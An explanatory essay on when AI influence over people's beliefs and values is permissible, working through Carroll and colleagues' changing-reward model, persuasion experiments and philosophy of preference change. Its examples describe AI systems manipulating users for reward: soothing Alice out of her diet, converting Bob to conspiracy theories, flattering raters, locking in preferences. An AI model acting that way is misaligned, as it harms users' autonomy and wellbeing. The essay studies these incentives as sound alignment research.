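# Reversibility, rate limits and transparency as criteria for permissible AI influence on beliefs and values

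## What it means for an AI system to influence beliefs and values

AI systems that advise people, keep them company or choose what they read change what those people believe and want. Researchers and ethicists have proposed reversibility, rate limits and transparency, among other conditions, for distinguishing acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request she might make for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot follow both instructions.

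In a second version, a developer has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. So it soothes her, she gives up her resolution, and she ends up eating badly and truly content. Alice later endorses what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified and might well have called it manipulation. In the first version Alice may simply have changed her mind, but here the assistant helped change it, and people have proposed the conditions for this situation.

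### Beliefs, preferences and values

The assistant may have changed Alice's beliefs, preferences or values, and it is not obvious which. A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that a daily burger will damage her heart. A preference is what she wants or would choose, from a passing craving to a plan for the next thirty years. A value is a lasting standard by which she judges what matters, including which of her preferences to act on. For example, she keeps to her diet despite a craving because she values her health.

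The assistant's soothing could have persuaded Alice that the risk is small, made the burger more tempting without changing her belief about the risk, or made her care less about her health. The difference matters for any remedy because Alice can check a belief about heart disease against evidence, but she has no comparable test for how much to care about living long.

What a person orders at a restaurant does not show whether her beliefs or her values have changed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a thin concept for this reason, since it ranks one option over another without recording why. On their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, beauty or health. Existing methods for learning what people want from their behaviour do not separate beliefs from values either, so Carroll and colleagues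 use the term "cognitive state" for everything that affects how a person evaluates things, including her emotions.

Values also change more slowly than the choices they guide. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, distinguish a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually shifts over years, from her value priorities, the values active while she makes a particular judgement. A conversation can change the priorities for an afternoon without changing the hierarchy.

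### Influence relative to what?

Influence here means a difference between how a person's beliefs or values develop with the AI system and how they would have developed under a stated baseline, such as the system doing nothing. The term has no definite meaning without a baseline.

Suppose that Alice, left to herself, would have dropped her diet within a month, but that a human dietitian would have kept her going for a year. The soothing assistant made little difference compared with leaving her alone, but it accounts for her whole relapse compared with the dietitian. Both statements can be true because they use different baselines.

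Carroll and colleagues make the point formally, within a mathematical model of a person whose standards of evaluation can change. Their baseline is a system that always takes no action, and they call the course that the person's standards would then follow the natural evolution. A system influences the person if

P(course of her standards | system) ≠ P(course of her standards | no action),

that is, if it alters the probabilities of the various ways in which her standards might develop. It follows that change and influence can come apart. People change their minds without any help, and such change is no influence of the system's. Conversely, an assistant that holds Alice to her diet when she would otherwise have drifted away from it has influenced her, although she looks just the same as before.

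Doing nothing is an awkward baseline to use in practice. A social media feed, for example, has to put posts in some order, and no order is plainly neutral. Carroll and colleagues concede that the baseline can be hard to pin down, and they advise more caution about influence where it is. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, let the baseline vary with the context, so the right comparison for a teaching system may be a human tutor. They add that a no-intervention baseline works well for limiting manipulation but badly where the person's current path already involves addiction or violence. Choosing a baseline is therefore partly a moral choice, and two people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about how much influence a system had.

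Experimenters face the same choice when they pick a control group. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults write advice on real dilemmas, one of them about a man offered a better-paid job in another city while his partner wants to stay. Before writing, three quarters of the participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to advocate values or recommend a decision. The other quarter read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. On a values questionnaire with a six-point scale, participants who talked with a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal concerns, chiefly achievement and status, than those who read the text.

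That figure measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of reading. It excludes the effect of the text itself, which the experiment could not measure because every group used AI at that stage. The conversations also took a few minutes longer, so some of the difference may come from the extra time. By the next task, which nobody did with AI, the gap between the groups had almost disappeared. In the terms defined above, the chatbots changed value priorities, but there is no sign that they changed values.

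In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group chatted about travel so that the researchers could subtract the effect of merely talking to a chatbot. The researchers then compared the changes in opinion with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers the same survey before and after reading balanced material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction in both settings, but the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans and the chats did not.

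Only the travel group is a baseline in the sense used here. The deliberative poll is a standard of good influence, and someone can accept the measurement without accepting that standard.

### Intended influence and influence as a by-product

A campaign that deploys a chatbot to win votes intends the chatbot to influence people, as does a clinic with a therapy chatbot or a school with a tutoring system. Carroll and colleagues note that advertisers, campaigners, therapists and teachers worked to change people long before AI. An operator who wants a particular change can reward the system for producing it.

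AI systems often influence people without anyone intending it. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post, commonly learns from users' clicks. If certain videos gradually turn users into people who click more, training will favour those videos, because the reward counts clicks the same way whether the system matched users' tastes or changed them. Chatbots learn from approval in a similar way. Developers ask people to compare answers and train the model towards the ones those people prefer. People may prefer an answer because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves out an awkward fact. Alice's assistant in the second story influenced her in this way, because its developer wanted her to be satisfied and changing her was the easiest way to achieve that.

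Carroll and colleagues call the danger an incentive for influence. An objective creates this incentive if every best way of achieving the objective changes how the person's standards develop, whatever the developer intended.

A model can also push people in one direction with no incentive to do so, merely because training left it with a leaning. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in Britain on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some held a spoken conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to maintain one side or the other, while others spoke to it without an assigned stance. A control group only recorded their own views aloud, so that the researchers could account for the effect of putting an opinion into words. Both assigned stances drew people towards them, the pro-feminist one more strongly.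 The model without an assigned stance also moved people in the pro-feminist direction, which the researchers attributed to tendencies from its training.

Even the models with an assigned stance were not told to persuade anyone, only to keep to their position where it was tenable, so they fall somewhere between a campaign chatbot and one that influences people unintentionally. Sycophancy, meaning flattering and conflict-avoiding behaviour, showed no association with how far opinions moved. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sycophancy is what changes minds, because nearly every conversation contained it, which left few conversations without it for comparison.

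### Why influence cannot be avoided altogether

The claim that influence is unavoidable concerns systems that people use, since a system that does nothing influences nobody if doing nothing is the baseline. The claim rests on evidence about how people form preferences.

Drawing on several decades of research, Kanwal and Tran argue that people often form a preference on the spot instead of recalling an existing one, so the wording of a question can affect the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. An assistant that explains the treatment has to use some wording, and that wording can affect what people prefer.

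Asking people about their intentions can itself affect what they do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests in which researchers asked people whether they intended or expected to do something, then looked at whether they did it. The questions raised the behaviour slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24). *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* describes an experiment in which students who had answered questions about their intention to exercise reported 12% more exercise two months later. However, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on the meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues, point out that another review of the same question reached a different conclusion, and they judge the case for using the effect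 in public health to be limited.

Choosing also seems to change how much people like things. In the classic experiment, people rate some items, choose between two they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected item's goes down. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn that this design has a serious flaw. Ratings are noisy, so the choice may only reveal a slight preference that the first rating missed, and the second rating would then shift even if the person had not changed. Experimenters can avoid this flaw by secretly letting chance decide the choice, because a random choice cannot reveal an existing preference. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people came to like faces more after apparently choosing them, although chance had decided the outcome.

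During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) gave voters a political survey, secretly altered their answers to place them in the opposite camp, and asked them to explain their views (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). Participants noticed at most 22% of the alterations, and their voting intentions afterwards shifted. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the same method in Argentina and found no shift in voting intentions (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). Participants there also felt less confident about the altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration, which suggests that they kept part of their original attitude. The evidence supports the modest claim that people form their preferences partly during interaction, but it does not show that they bring nothing of their own to it.

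An AI assistant that asks Alice what she wants to eat, or offers her a choice of three restaurants, may already have affected her answer slightly. The chatbots in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues were instructed to leave the judgement to the user, but they still changed what people gave weight to, because any such conversation involves choices about which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each.

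### Four proposed conditions

If some influence is bound to occur, a rule has to separate one influence from another. Four conditions recur in the proposals:

- Reversibility: the person can return to an earlier state of belief or value at acceptable cost.
- Limits on rate and size: the system may move a person only so far in a given time, and only so far in total.
- Transparency about intent: the person knows what the influence is meant to achieve, which is more than knowing that the speaker is an AI.
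- Consent: the person agreed to the influence beforehand, with an adequate understanding of what it involved.

Reversibility, rate limits and transparency can each be treated as a necessary condition, a sufficient condition or evidence of permissibility. If a criterion is necessary, any influence that fails it is impermissible, whatever its other merits. If it is sufficient, any influence that meets it is permissible. If it is only evidence, which is the weakest reading, it counts for or against an influence but can be outweighed.

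Alice's case shows why the role of consent matters. She agreed at the start to an assistant that would refuse her. If consent is sufficient, the assistant may keep refusing her however loudly she objects later. If consent is only necessary, her early agreement meets one requirement, but the refusals may still be unacceptable. If consent is evidence, her early request and her later one both count, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

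## Why neither forbidding influence nor allowing all of it works

Conditions such as reversibility and disclosure are worth considering because two simpler rules fail. One forbids an AI system to change people at all, and the other lets it change them freely so long as they end up satisfied. Carroll and colleagues examined both rules, and several others, in the model they use to define influence. These two fail even in tiny examples where the system has only two actions and the designer knows exactly how the person will react.

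### A person whose standards can change

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an AI system that acts step by step. A Markov decision process contains the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The designer looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that gives the highest total score over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, H.

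A single reward function suits a person whose standards never change, and much of current practice assumes people are like that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training AI models from people's ratings, points out that preferences drift constantly and may shift even while someone labels a long series of examples. The training method still compresses these preferences into one function that outputs one number.

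Carroll and colleagues replace the single function with a family of them, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It includes a set Θ of evaluation parameters. Each parameter θ stands for a cognitive state the person might be in, and it has its own reward function:

R(s, a, s′ | θ)

This is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step in which the system takes action a and the world moves from state s to state s′. The transition rule now gives the probabilities of both the next state and the next θ, based on the present state, the present θ and the system's action. An action can therefore change how the person will score later steps.

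A person in one cognitive state can also score steps she would go through in another. For example, a sober person may have firm views about whether her friends should give her the car keys when she is drunk, but reject those views once she is drunk, and the model includes both opinions.

The baseline remains the natural evolution, the course that θ takes under inaction.

Sometimes one policy scores best whichever θ is used to score it, and then it's clear what the system should do. Carroll and colleagues call every other case normatively ambiguous, because somebody has to decide which θ's scores count. They compare eight ways of deciding. Counting the changed person's scores gives the system a reason to change people. Counting only the scores of some fixed version of the person can trap them in their present views or push them into a life they hate. Looking only one step ahead misses delayed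 harm, and the rules strict enough to avoid all these problems mostly leave the system doing nothing.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and being left alone for one step turns him back. Bob scores the two actions as follows.

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows conspiracy theories |
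|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, while converted Bob wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops believing.

Suppose the system's reward is Bob's own evaluation at each moment. Its total is then

U is the sum of the rewards R from step 0 to step H−1, with each step's reward evaluated using θ at that step.

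Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement over long periods approximate it, because they count each click when the user makes it.

If the system leaves Bob alone, it collects 10 per step, or 10H over H steps. If it converts him, ordinary Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and converted Bob scores each later one at 100, so the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. Over two steps, conversion yields 0 and inaction 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, conversion yields 100 and inaction 30, so it converts him, and the gap grows by 90 with each additional step.

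If ordinary Bob objected more strongly, conversion would still score higher over a long enough horizon. Even if he scored the first exposure at −1,000,000, that would happen once the horizon reached 11,113 steps, because the penalty applies only once while the benefit continues for as long as the system runs.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the point. It covers finite DR-MDPs with two cognitive states, "before" and "after", in which every action has a certain outcome. The person moves from before to after only if the system takes a particular influencing action, and can never move back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step under policy π, starting from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state just after the influence. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

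r̄(π, s*, after) − max r̄(π′, s₀, before) > ε,

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences the person. In words: if the system can keep the changed person even slightly more satisfied on average than it could ever keep the unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing them.

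The proof uses the same arithmetic as Bob's case. Reaching the point of influence takes a fixed number of steps and sets the influencing policy back by a fixed amount. After that, the policy gains more than ε per step on its rivals, so its total gain grows without limit and eventually exceeds the initial setback.

The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, since he recovers whenever the system leaves him alone, but the result is the same because the optimal policy never leaves him alone. The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition. If conversion had made Bob so miserable that he scored everything at −100, converting him would not have been optimal at any horizon. Finally, the theorem describes optimal policies, which a real system may never find. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether deployed recommenders have found such harmful long-term strategies.

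### Shortening the horizon

If long planning horizons cause the trouble, one remedy is to shorten them. This works with Bob, because a system that plans only two steps ahead leaves him alone. But a short horizon also rules out all slow influence, which includes teaching someone a difficult idea as well as gradually manipulating them.

But a short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now but lowers their trust in the feed later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead serves clickbait, and a longer horizon gives it an incentive to serve less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Yet a longer horizon may also let a system learn to make viewing compulsive, which takes more steps than attracting a click with a misleading headline.

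The horizons that make influence optimal do not always lie above a single threshold. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, influence gives a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards, while doing nothing gives 1 at every step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 steps would therefore create an incentive to influence, and lengthening it further to 20 would remove that incentive.

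It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. A recommender that picks each video to maximise the predicted length of the whole viewing session seems to optimise one choice at a time. But if its operator keeps retraining it on the results, it can approach the policy that a long-horizon learner would find. The proof of this assumes accurate predictions and a stable environment, which real platforms rarely have, but it shows that it isn't safe to assume such a system looks only one step ahead.

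### Letting the changed person judge

Under free permission, any influence the person approves of would be acceptable. One version, real-time reward, at least counts ordinary Bob's protest once. The other lets the person at the end of the interaction score everything that came before, which has some appeal because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight.

Under final scoring, though, the system converts Bob even with a horizon of one step. If it shows him the material, the converted Bob gives that step 100, whereas an ordinary Bob who was left alone would give it 10. Bob would have given the exposure −100 before his conversion, but that score isn't counted because the scoring takes place afterward.

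Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots from human ratings. Raters judge an answer after reading it, when any persuasion in it has already affected them. The researchers admit that the comparison stretches the idea of preference change, since it treats each word of an answer as a step that might change the reader.

Real-time scoring can also favour influence that no version of the person wants. Suppose someone scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before she is influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterwards. She prefers inaction either way, but she scores both options higher once influenced, so the highest-scoring policy influences her at every step except the last. Over three steps, this policy scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for leaving her alone.

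Concluding that she is better off because 45 is more than 15, whatever she would have chosen, requires assuming that scores given at different times lie on one scale and that a life goes better when the sum is larger. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Even if both were true, a designer would still need accurate scores, and each version of the person has a motive to exaggerate. If conversion were really so bad, ordinary Bob could have reported something far worse than −100, knowing how long it would last. But converted Bob could then raise his own figures in response, and ordinary Bob could lower his again. This back-and-forth, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting, never settles on a pair of numbers.

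### Forbidding influence

A ban is easy to write down, because it only turns the definition of influence into a constraint. The system may maximise real-time reward, but only with policies that satisfy

P(course of θ | policy) = P(course of θ | inaction).

This protects Bob. His system has two actions and one of them changes him, so only inaction remains.

The equality also excludes beneficial changes, because it applies regardless of a change's size or direction and whether the person asked for it. Since θ includes beliefs and emotions, a pupil who comes to understand fractions, and rates her exercises differently as a result, has departed from her natural evolution. A therapy chatbot would likewise break the rule by relieving somebody's despair.

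In principle, the constraint allows help that does not affect the person's evaluations, such as finding a train time. But Carroll and colleagues tabulate the best policies for five examples, and under this constraint the best policy is the default in all five. In four examples the system does nothing, and in the fifth, the clickbait case, it shows the ordinary news that the feed would have carried anyway.

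One of the five cases shows why this is too strict. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise, which would leave her energised, or do nothing. When tired, she doesn't want nudges, but when energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she will be tired and resent it. Her scores are the same as Bob's. When tired, she gives inaction 10 and a nudge −100, and when energised, she gives inaction −100 and a nudge 100.

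Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. No rule based only on states, actions, transitions and scores can do both, because the two cases are identical in all of these. Banning influence prevents the system from nudging Diana, while allowing all influence lets it nudge Bob as well. This seems to be the paper's most important result for this question. It does not depend on the particular numbers, and more data about their preferences would not help if those preferences really do match.

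One objection is that the model is incomplete, and a good designer would add whatever makes Bob's case different. That is fair, and Carroll and colleagues largely accept it, though they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people and express it as scores. But if the model is incomplete in this way, the missing facts are what separate good influence from bad, and a ban on influence isn't based on them.

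Societies also do not hold human institutions to a similar ban. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education, which aims to shape what children want, and to public health, which treats a desire to smoke as a proper target for intervention when it stems from addiction or misinformation. They also cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience. If addiction or subordination has already shaped some of what people want, a rule that preserves the natural evolution of preferences preserves those effects too.

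### Judging by the person as they were

A more promising idea is to have the person, as they were at the start, score everything. The system can change Bob, but it can't change the initial Bob who does the scoring, so it appears to have nothing to gain by changing him. This works if the system meets ordinary Bob, because the system then leaves him alone.

If the system first learns Bob's standards when he is already a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy material. If he happened to recover, the system would convert him again, regardless of what he wanted by then. This is lock-in for a single person, because the system protects the standards it first learned from any later revision. Periodically asking Bob what he wants may not help, because the system will have kept him a conspiracy theorist who asks for more of the same material.

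An AI can lock in a person's preferences without persuading them of anything. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The player at first enjoys only delivering plates, but doing any task makes her like it more, and putting a single onion in the pot would move her halfway towards preferring onions. A robot that serves her initial preference has a reason to block her from reaching the pot, and would do so even when adding the onion would improve the score she is playing for.

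The researcher Nora Ammann argues that obstructing legitimate value change can itself wrong people. A society that arbitrarily kept its members from pursuits through which people come to care about new things would take away some of their freedom to shape their own lives. An assistant that suggests only hobbies and friends that suit its user's existing tastes does something similar on a small scale. The strict ban obstructs change less than initial scoring does, since it leaves alone whatever change would have happened without the system. But it also prevents the system from helping people who want to change and can't do so on their own.

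Scoring an AI's influence by a person's initial standards can also lead the person to abandon those standards. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will find that he dislikes it.

By the ambitious Derek's standards, the best policy is to get him writing and keep him writing. Once he becomes a poet, he scores every further step at −10 and would like to stop, but the policy is judged only by the ambitious Derek's scores. The payoffs could be changed to make the poet arbitrarily miserable without changing the recommendation. Derek can't get what he wants most without being changed, so a system can have good reason to change him while giving no weight to what he thinks afterwards.

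Choosing a different version of Derek as the judge does not solve this. Each step could be scored by the person he would have been at that point without the system, a rule Carroll and others tried in 2022 on simulated users of a recommender system. This avoids holding people to their initial values, but Derek would stay ambitious if left to himself, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. The rule also excludes any improvement beyond what would have happened anyway.

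Another option is to defer to an ideal judge, such as Derek if he were fully informed and thinking clearly. On this view, people have deeper values that do not really change, and the system should serve those. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find out what these values are. To infer them from inconsistent choices, a designer must already know how the person tends to err, and the choices alone generally do not reveal that. It is also impossible to make Derek fully informed and ask him. In practice, somebody else would have to decide what the ideal Derek wants, and the assistant would then impose that decision on the actual Derek.

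### Influence that every version of the person prefers

Carroll and colleagues propose a compromise of their own. They allow a policy if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction. Writing V(π | θ) for the expected total score of policy π when θ does all the scoring, the condition is

V(π | θ) ≥ V(inaction | θ) for every θ in Θ.

They call such a policy unambiguously desirable. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The condition for passing resembles a rule in game theory that nobody should do worse by joining a deal than by staying out. It also extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's suggestion that a nudge is acceptable if the person judges it beneficial both before and after.

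Unlike the ban, this rule permits some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could encourage either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, so no single policy is best according to every version of Taylor. But all three versions, including the undecided one, rank staying stuck last, so the rule permits encouraging either career. Applying the rule also doesn't require comparing one version's scores with another's, which avoids the dispute about whether the scores share a scale.

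Ordinary Bob objects to being converted, tired Diana objects to the nudge, and Derek, as an unhappy poet, objects to having become one. Under the rule, each objection is enough to block the policy. That leaves only inaction, which always passes because it is never worse than itself. The rule therefore helps Diana no more than the ban did.

The condition is so strict largely because it covers every cognitive state that some policy could produce, including those that no sensible policy would produce. If the system could turn Bob into a fanatic by months of indoctrination, that fanatic's scores count even when the system is only deciding whether to recommend Bob a decent newspaper. So the more ways a system has of changing people, the harder it is for any of its actions to pass.

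The rule may also be too lenient. In one of the five examples in the table, a man drinks too little water, and his AI system can make him aim to drink more by raising his anxiety about dehydration. Here the compromise is to frighten him a little rather than do nothing, a policy Carroll and colleagues mark as hard to assess. When versions of a person agree, they agree about the results he gets, but he may have good reason to object to how the system got them.

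Carroll and colleagues suggest that where only inaction passes, developers might ask whether to build the system at all. That is sensible for a feed that spreads conspiracy theories, but much less convincing for a personal trainer, whose job includes overcoming some resistance from a tired client.

### What a condition in between would have to achieve

Bob's and Diana's scores are the same, so an intermediate condition has to use something else to separate their cases. The obvious candidates are facts about how the change happens: whether Diana hired the trainer, whether she knows what the nudges are for, how hard the trainer pushes, and whether she can switch it off and return to her old habits. None of these facts appears in the payoffs, and each corresponds to one of the four proposed conditions.

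A workable condition also has to limit the authority of a person's judgment both before and after the influence. Their later approval cannot settle whether the influence was permissible, because the system may have produced that approval. But if their earlier disapproval always settles it, nobody can learn to value something they used to dismiss. The condition also has to allow some departure from the natural evolution of a person's beliefs and values, which the ban did not, so somebody must decide how much departure is too much.

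Kanwal and Tran describe the goal as keeping the development of a person's values coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in evidence, bounded against manipulation and empowering under uncertainty. These are reasonable aims, but they would have to be defined much more precisely before a developer could check a system against them. Such checks matter because the DR-MDP examples assume a designer who knows every reward function and exactly how each action will change the person. No real developer knows this, so a usable condition must depend on what someone can observe while the system is running.

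Bob's case also shows a problem with reversibility, perhaps the most intuitive of the four criteria. In the model, he can always go back after a single step of being left alone, but the system that profits from his conversion controls whether he gets that step.

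## Reversibility: what it takes to be able to go back

People take risks more readily when they can undo the result. A tenant who can leave at a month's notice will try a flat that would be too risky to take on a ten-year lease. Under a reversibility criterion, an AI system may change what people believe or value as long as they can return to their earlier state without too much difficulty. In theory, Bob easily meets this condition, but it gives him almost no protection because "going back" can mean several different things.

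### Five things "reversible" can mean

Suppose Nadia has voted for the same party all her life. She spends a month discussing politics with a chatbot and comes round to the rival party. Someone who calls this change reversible might mean any of the following:

- Fading: the change disappears by itself once the conversations stop.
- Restorability: some process would bring her old views back, whoever has to carry it out and whatever it costs.
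- Easy return: Nadia herself can get back to her old views with little effort or expense.
- Willingness: if the change was a mistake, the changed Nadia would still want to go back.
- No lasting consequences: in the meantime she did nothing she can't take back, such as casting a vote, giving away her savings or breaking with her brother.

A change can be reversible in one of these ways but not in the others. If only a year of counselling would bring back Nadia's old views, they are restorable, but she has no easy return. If her new views would fade within a week but the election falls in that week, the vote she casts under them still counts. She might also be able to recover her old outlook in an afternoon by rereading her old newspaper, but see no reason to do so.

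Software engineers have a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts these agents' actions into five classes by what the user could later restore or compensate for. For example, an agent can delete a public message, but the people who read it may still know what it contained. The classification also separates reversibility from severity. This matters for Nadia too, because a change of mind that lasts only a week can still be serious.

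The requirement that people can easily go back has a well-known precedent in the ethics of nudging. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in *Nudge* (2008), require a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid". A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level meets this requirement because customers can still easily choose cake.

Being able to opt out protects a person's choices but does not by itself protect her preferences. A customer who likes cake can still take it when fruit is placed at eye level, but if six months of that arrangement leave her with no taste for cake, she will no longer want to. Likewise, an off switch on an AI companion lets a user stop the conversations but does not restore the wants he had before they began. Switching it off protects his preferences only if he does so before they change, and when the influence is slow, there is no obvious moment to do it.

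### The option-value argument

The main reason for favouring reversible influence is what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody is sure that the change would be good for the person.
2. People will know more about this later.
3. If the change turns out to be bad, someone will then reverse it.

It follows that a reversible change is better than an otherwise identical permanent one, and may be acceptable where the permanent one is not.

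A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the last premise. Let p be the probability that the change is good, G the benefit if it is, and L the loss if it is bad and lasts. Let q be the probability that someone reverses a bad change, and c the cost of living with it until then and undoing it. The expected value of the influence is

pG − (1 − p)[qc + (1 − q)L].

For a permanent change q is zero, so reversibility adds (1 − p)q(L − c).

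If p = 0.6, G = 10, L = 20 and c = 2, a permanent change is worth −2 on average, and one that somebody is certain to reverse if it goes badly is worth 5.2. The influence breaks even when q is about 0.28. Below that, people can reverse a bad change but do so too rarely to justify the risk.

The formula leaves out mistaken reversals. A drinker three weeks into sobriety can easily go back to drinking, but that ease does not help him. Easy return therefore helps only if people use it to escape bad changes more than to abandon good ones. The argument also depends on real uncertainty at the start about whether a change will be good. It does not justify allowing a change that everyone already expects to be harmful, however easy the change would be to undo.

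### When the influence changes the judge

Before anyone reverses a bad change, someone has to judge that it is bad. Most proposals leave that judgment to the person who changed, but influence can alter the standards this person judges by.

Bob's conversion fades by itself, and going back takes him no effort. But the converted Bob wants the system to continue. If the decision is his, q is close to zero and the option to go back is worth almost nothing.

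Kanwal and Tran's test of reflective endorsement has this difficulty. It would allow a system's policy only if the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences, stays below a set tolerance. Bob is not dissatisfied after his conversion, so the conversion passes. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement over a longer window, but this would help Bob only if the system left him alone for part of that window.

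Asking the person to think harder may not reverse the influence either. In *Beyond History*, a paper on personal autonomy, Weimer (2009) points out that a mind-controller need not damage the victim's ability to reflect. The controller could make the implanted values so central to her identity that she mostly uses them to assess the rest of her life and seldom assesses the values themselves. Reflecting at length could then leave her more convinced of them.

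The premise holds up better in ordinary cases. If an assistant persuades someone to try a restaurant, the diner will judge the advice by eating there, with tastes that the assistant did not change. The option-value argument works when people will judge a change by a standard that the change did not affect. The standard's independence is a matter of degree, and it is easier to establish for a belief about a restaurant than for a political conversion.

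However, someone's refusal to go back does not prove that influence has corrupted their judgement. A man who has learned to love opera will also turn down an offer to restore his old indifference.

### Sour grapes, habits and learning

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when it changes to fit what is available, as when La Fontaine's fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are too green. On his account, such preferences tend to reverse when the option returns, so the fox would want the grapes again if the vine were lowered. Preferences formed by learning don't reverse so simply. Someone who has tried both city and country life, and found that the country suits her, does not change her mind merely because a flat in the city becomes available.

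Reversibility is an awkward criterion for permissible influence. Suppose a careers chatbot tells a teenager that medical school is out of reach for a family like hers, and she stops wanting to go. Two years later she hears of a grant and wants to go again. Her change of preference was reversible, but the chatbot still wronged her, and she may have dropped chemistry in the meantime. If a biology tutor gives her a lasting fascination with cells, she can't undo that change, yet most people would thank the tutor. Treating reversibility as necessary would rule out the tutor's influence, and treating it as sufficient could allow the chatbot's.

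Elster also counts habit among the irreversible changes, and from the outside habit looks much like learning. A man who moves back to the countryside after working in the city may know what suits him, or he may be hooked on what he is used to. The same is true of someone who finds human company dull after three years with an AI companion. The fact that such a preference has lasted doesn't show whether it came from learning or habit.

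*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with people whose moral judgements shift over time, and comes to a similar view about which judgements an AI should follow. Whether it should follow the earlier or later ones depends on why they differ. There is more reason to follow the later judgements if the person has settled on a view by then, but someone whose view is still forming may need to consider more cases first.

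Elster's contrast can reveal an adaptive preference only if someone restores the option. This makes it hard to use when the option is permanently gone, or when the person never had it and must guess what it would be like.

One could require only that people remain able to revise a belief or value when they meet good reasons to. This weaker requirement fits learning better than full reversal does. A pupil who understands fractions cannot decide to stop understanding them, but she can drop a rule if someone shows her that it is wrong. The biology tutor would pass this test, and a system that left its users unwilling to consider objections would fail. The test is harder to apply than one for reversal, because someone has to judge which reasons are good.

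### Values a person cannot shed

The philosopher Alfred Mele has developed a similar condition. He imagines an addiction specialist who, after careful thought, makes herself dependent on heroin to study addiction from the inside. Later she realises the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and judges it best to get rid of her desire for heroin at once, but she can't. Although she formed the desire autonomously, Mele argues that she is no longer autonomous in continuing to have it.

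As Weimer reports it, Mele's condition is that a person autonomously possesses a desire during some period only if either

- she is capable of shedding it during that period, or
- she is incapable of shedding it but does not rationally judge it best to do so.

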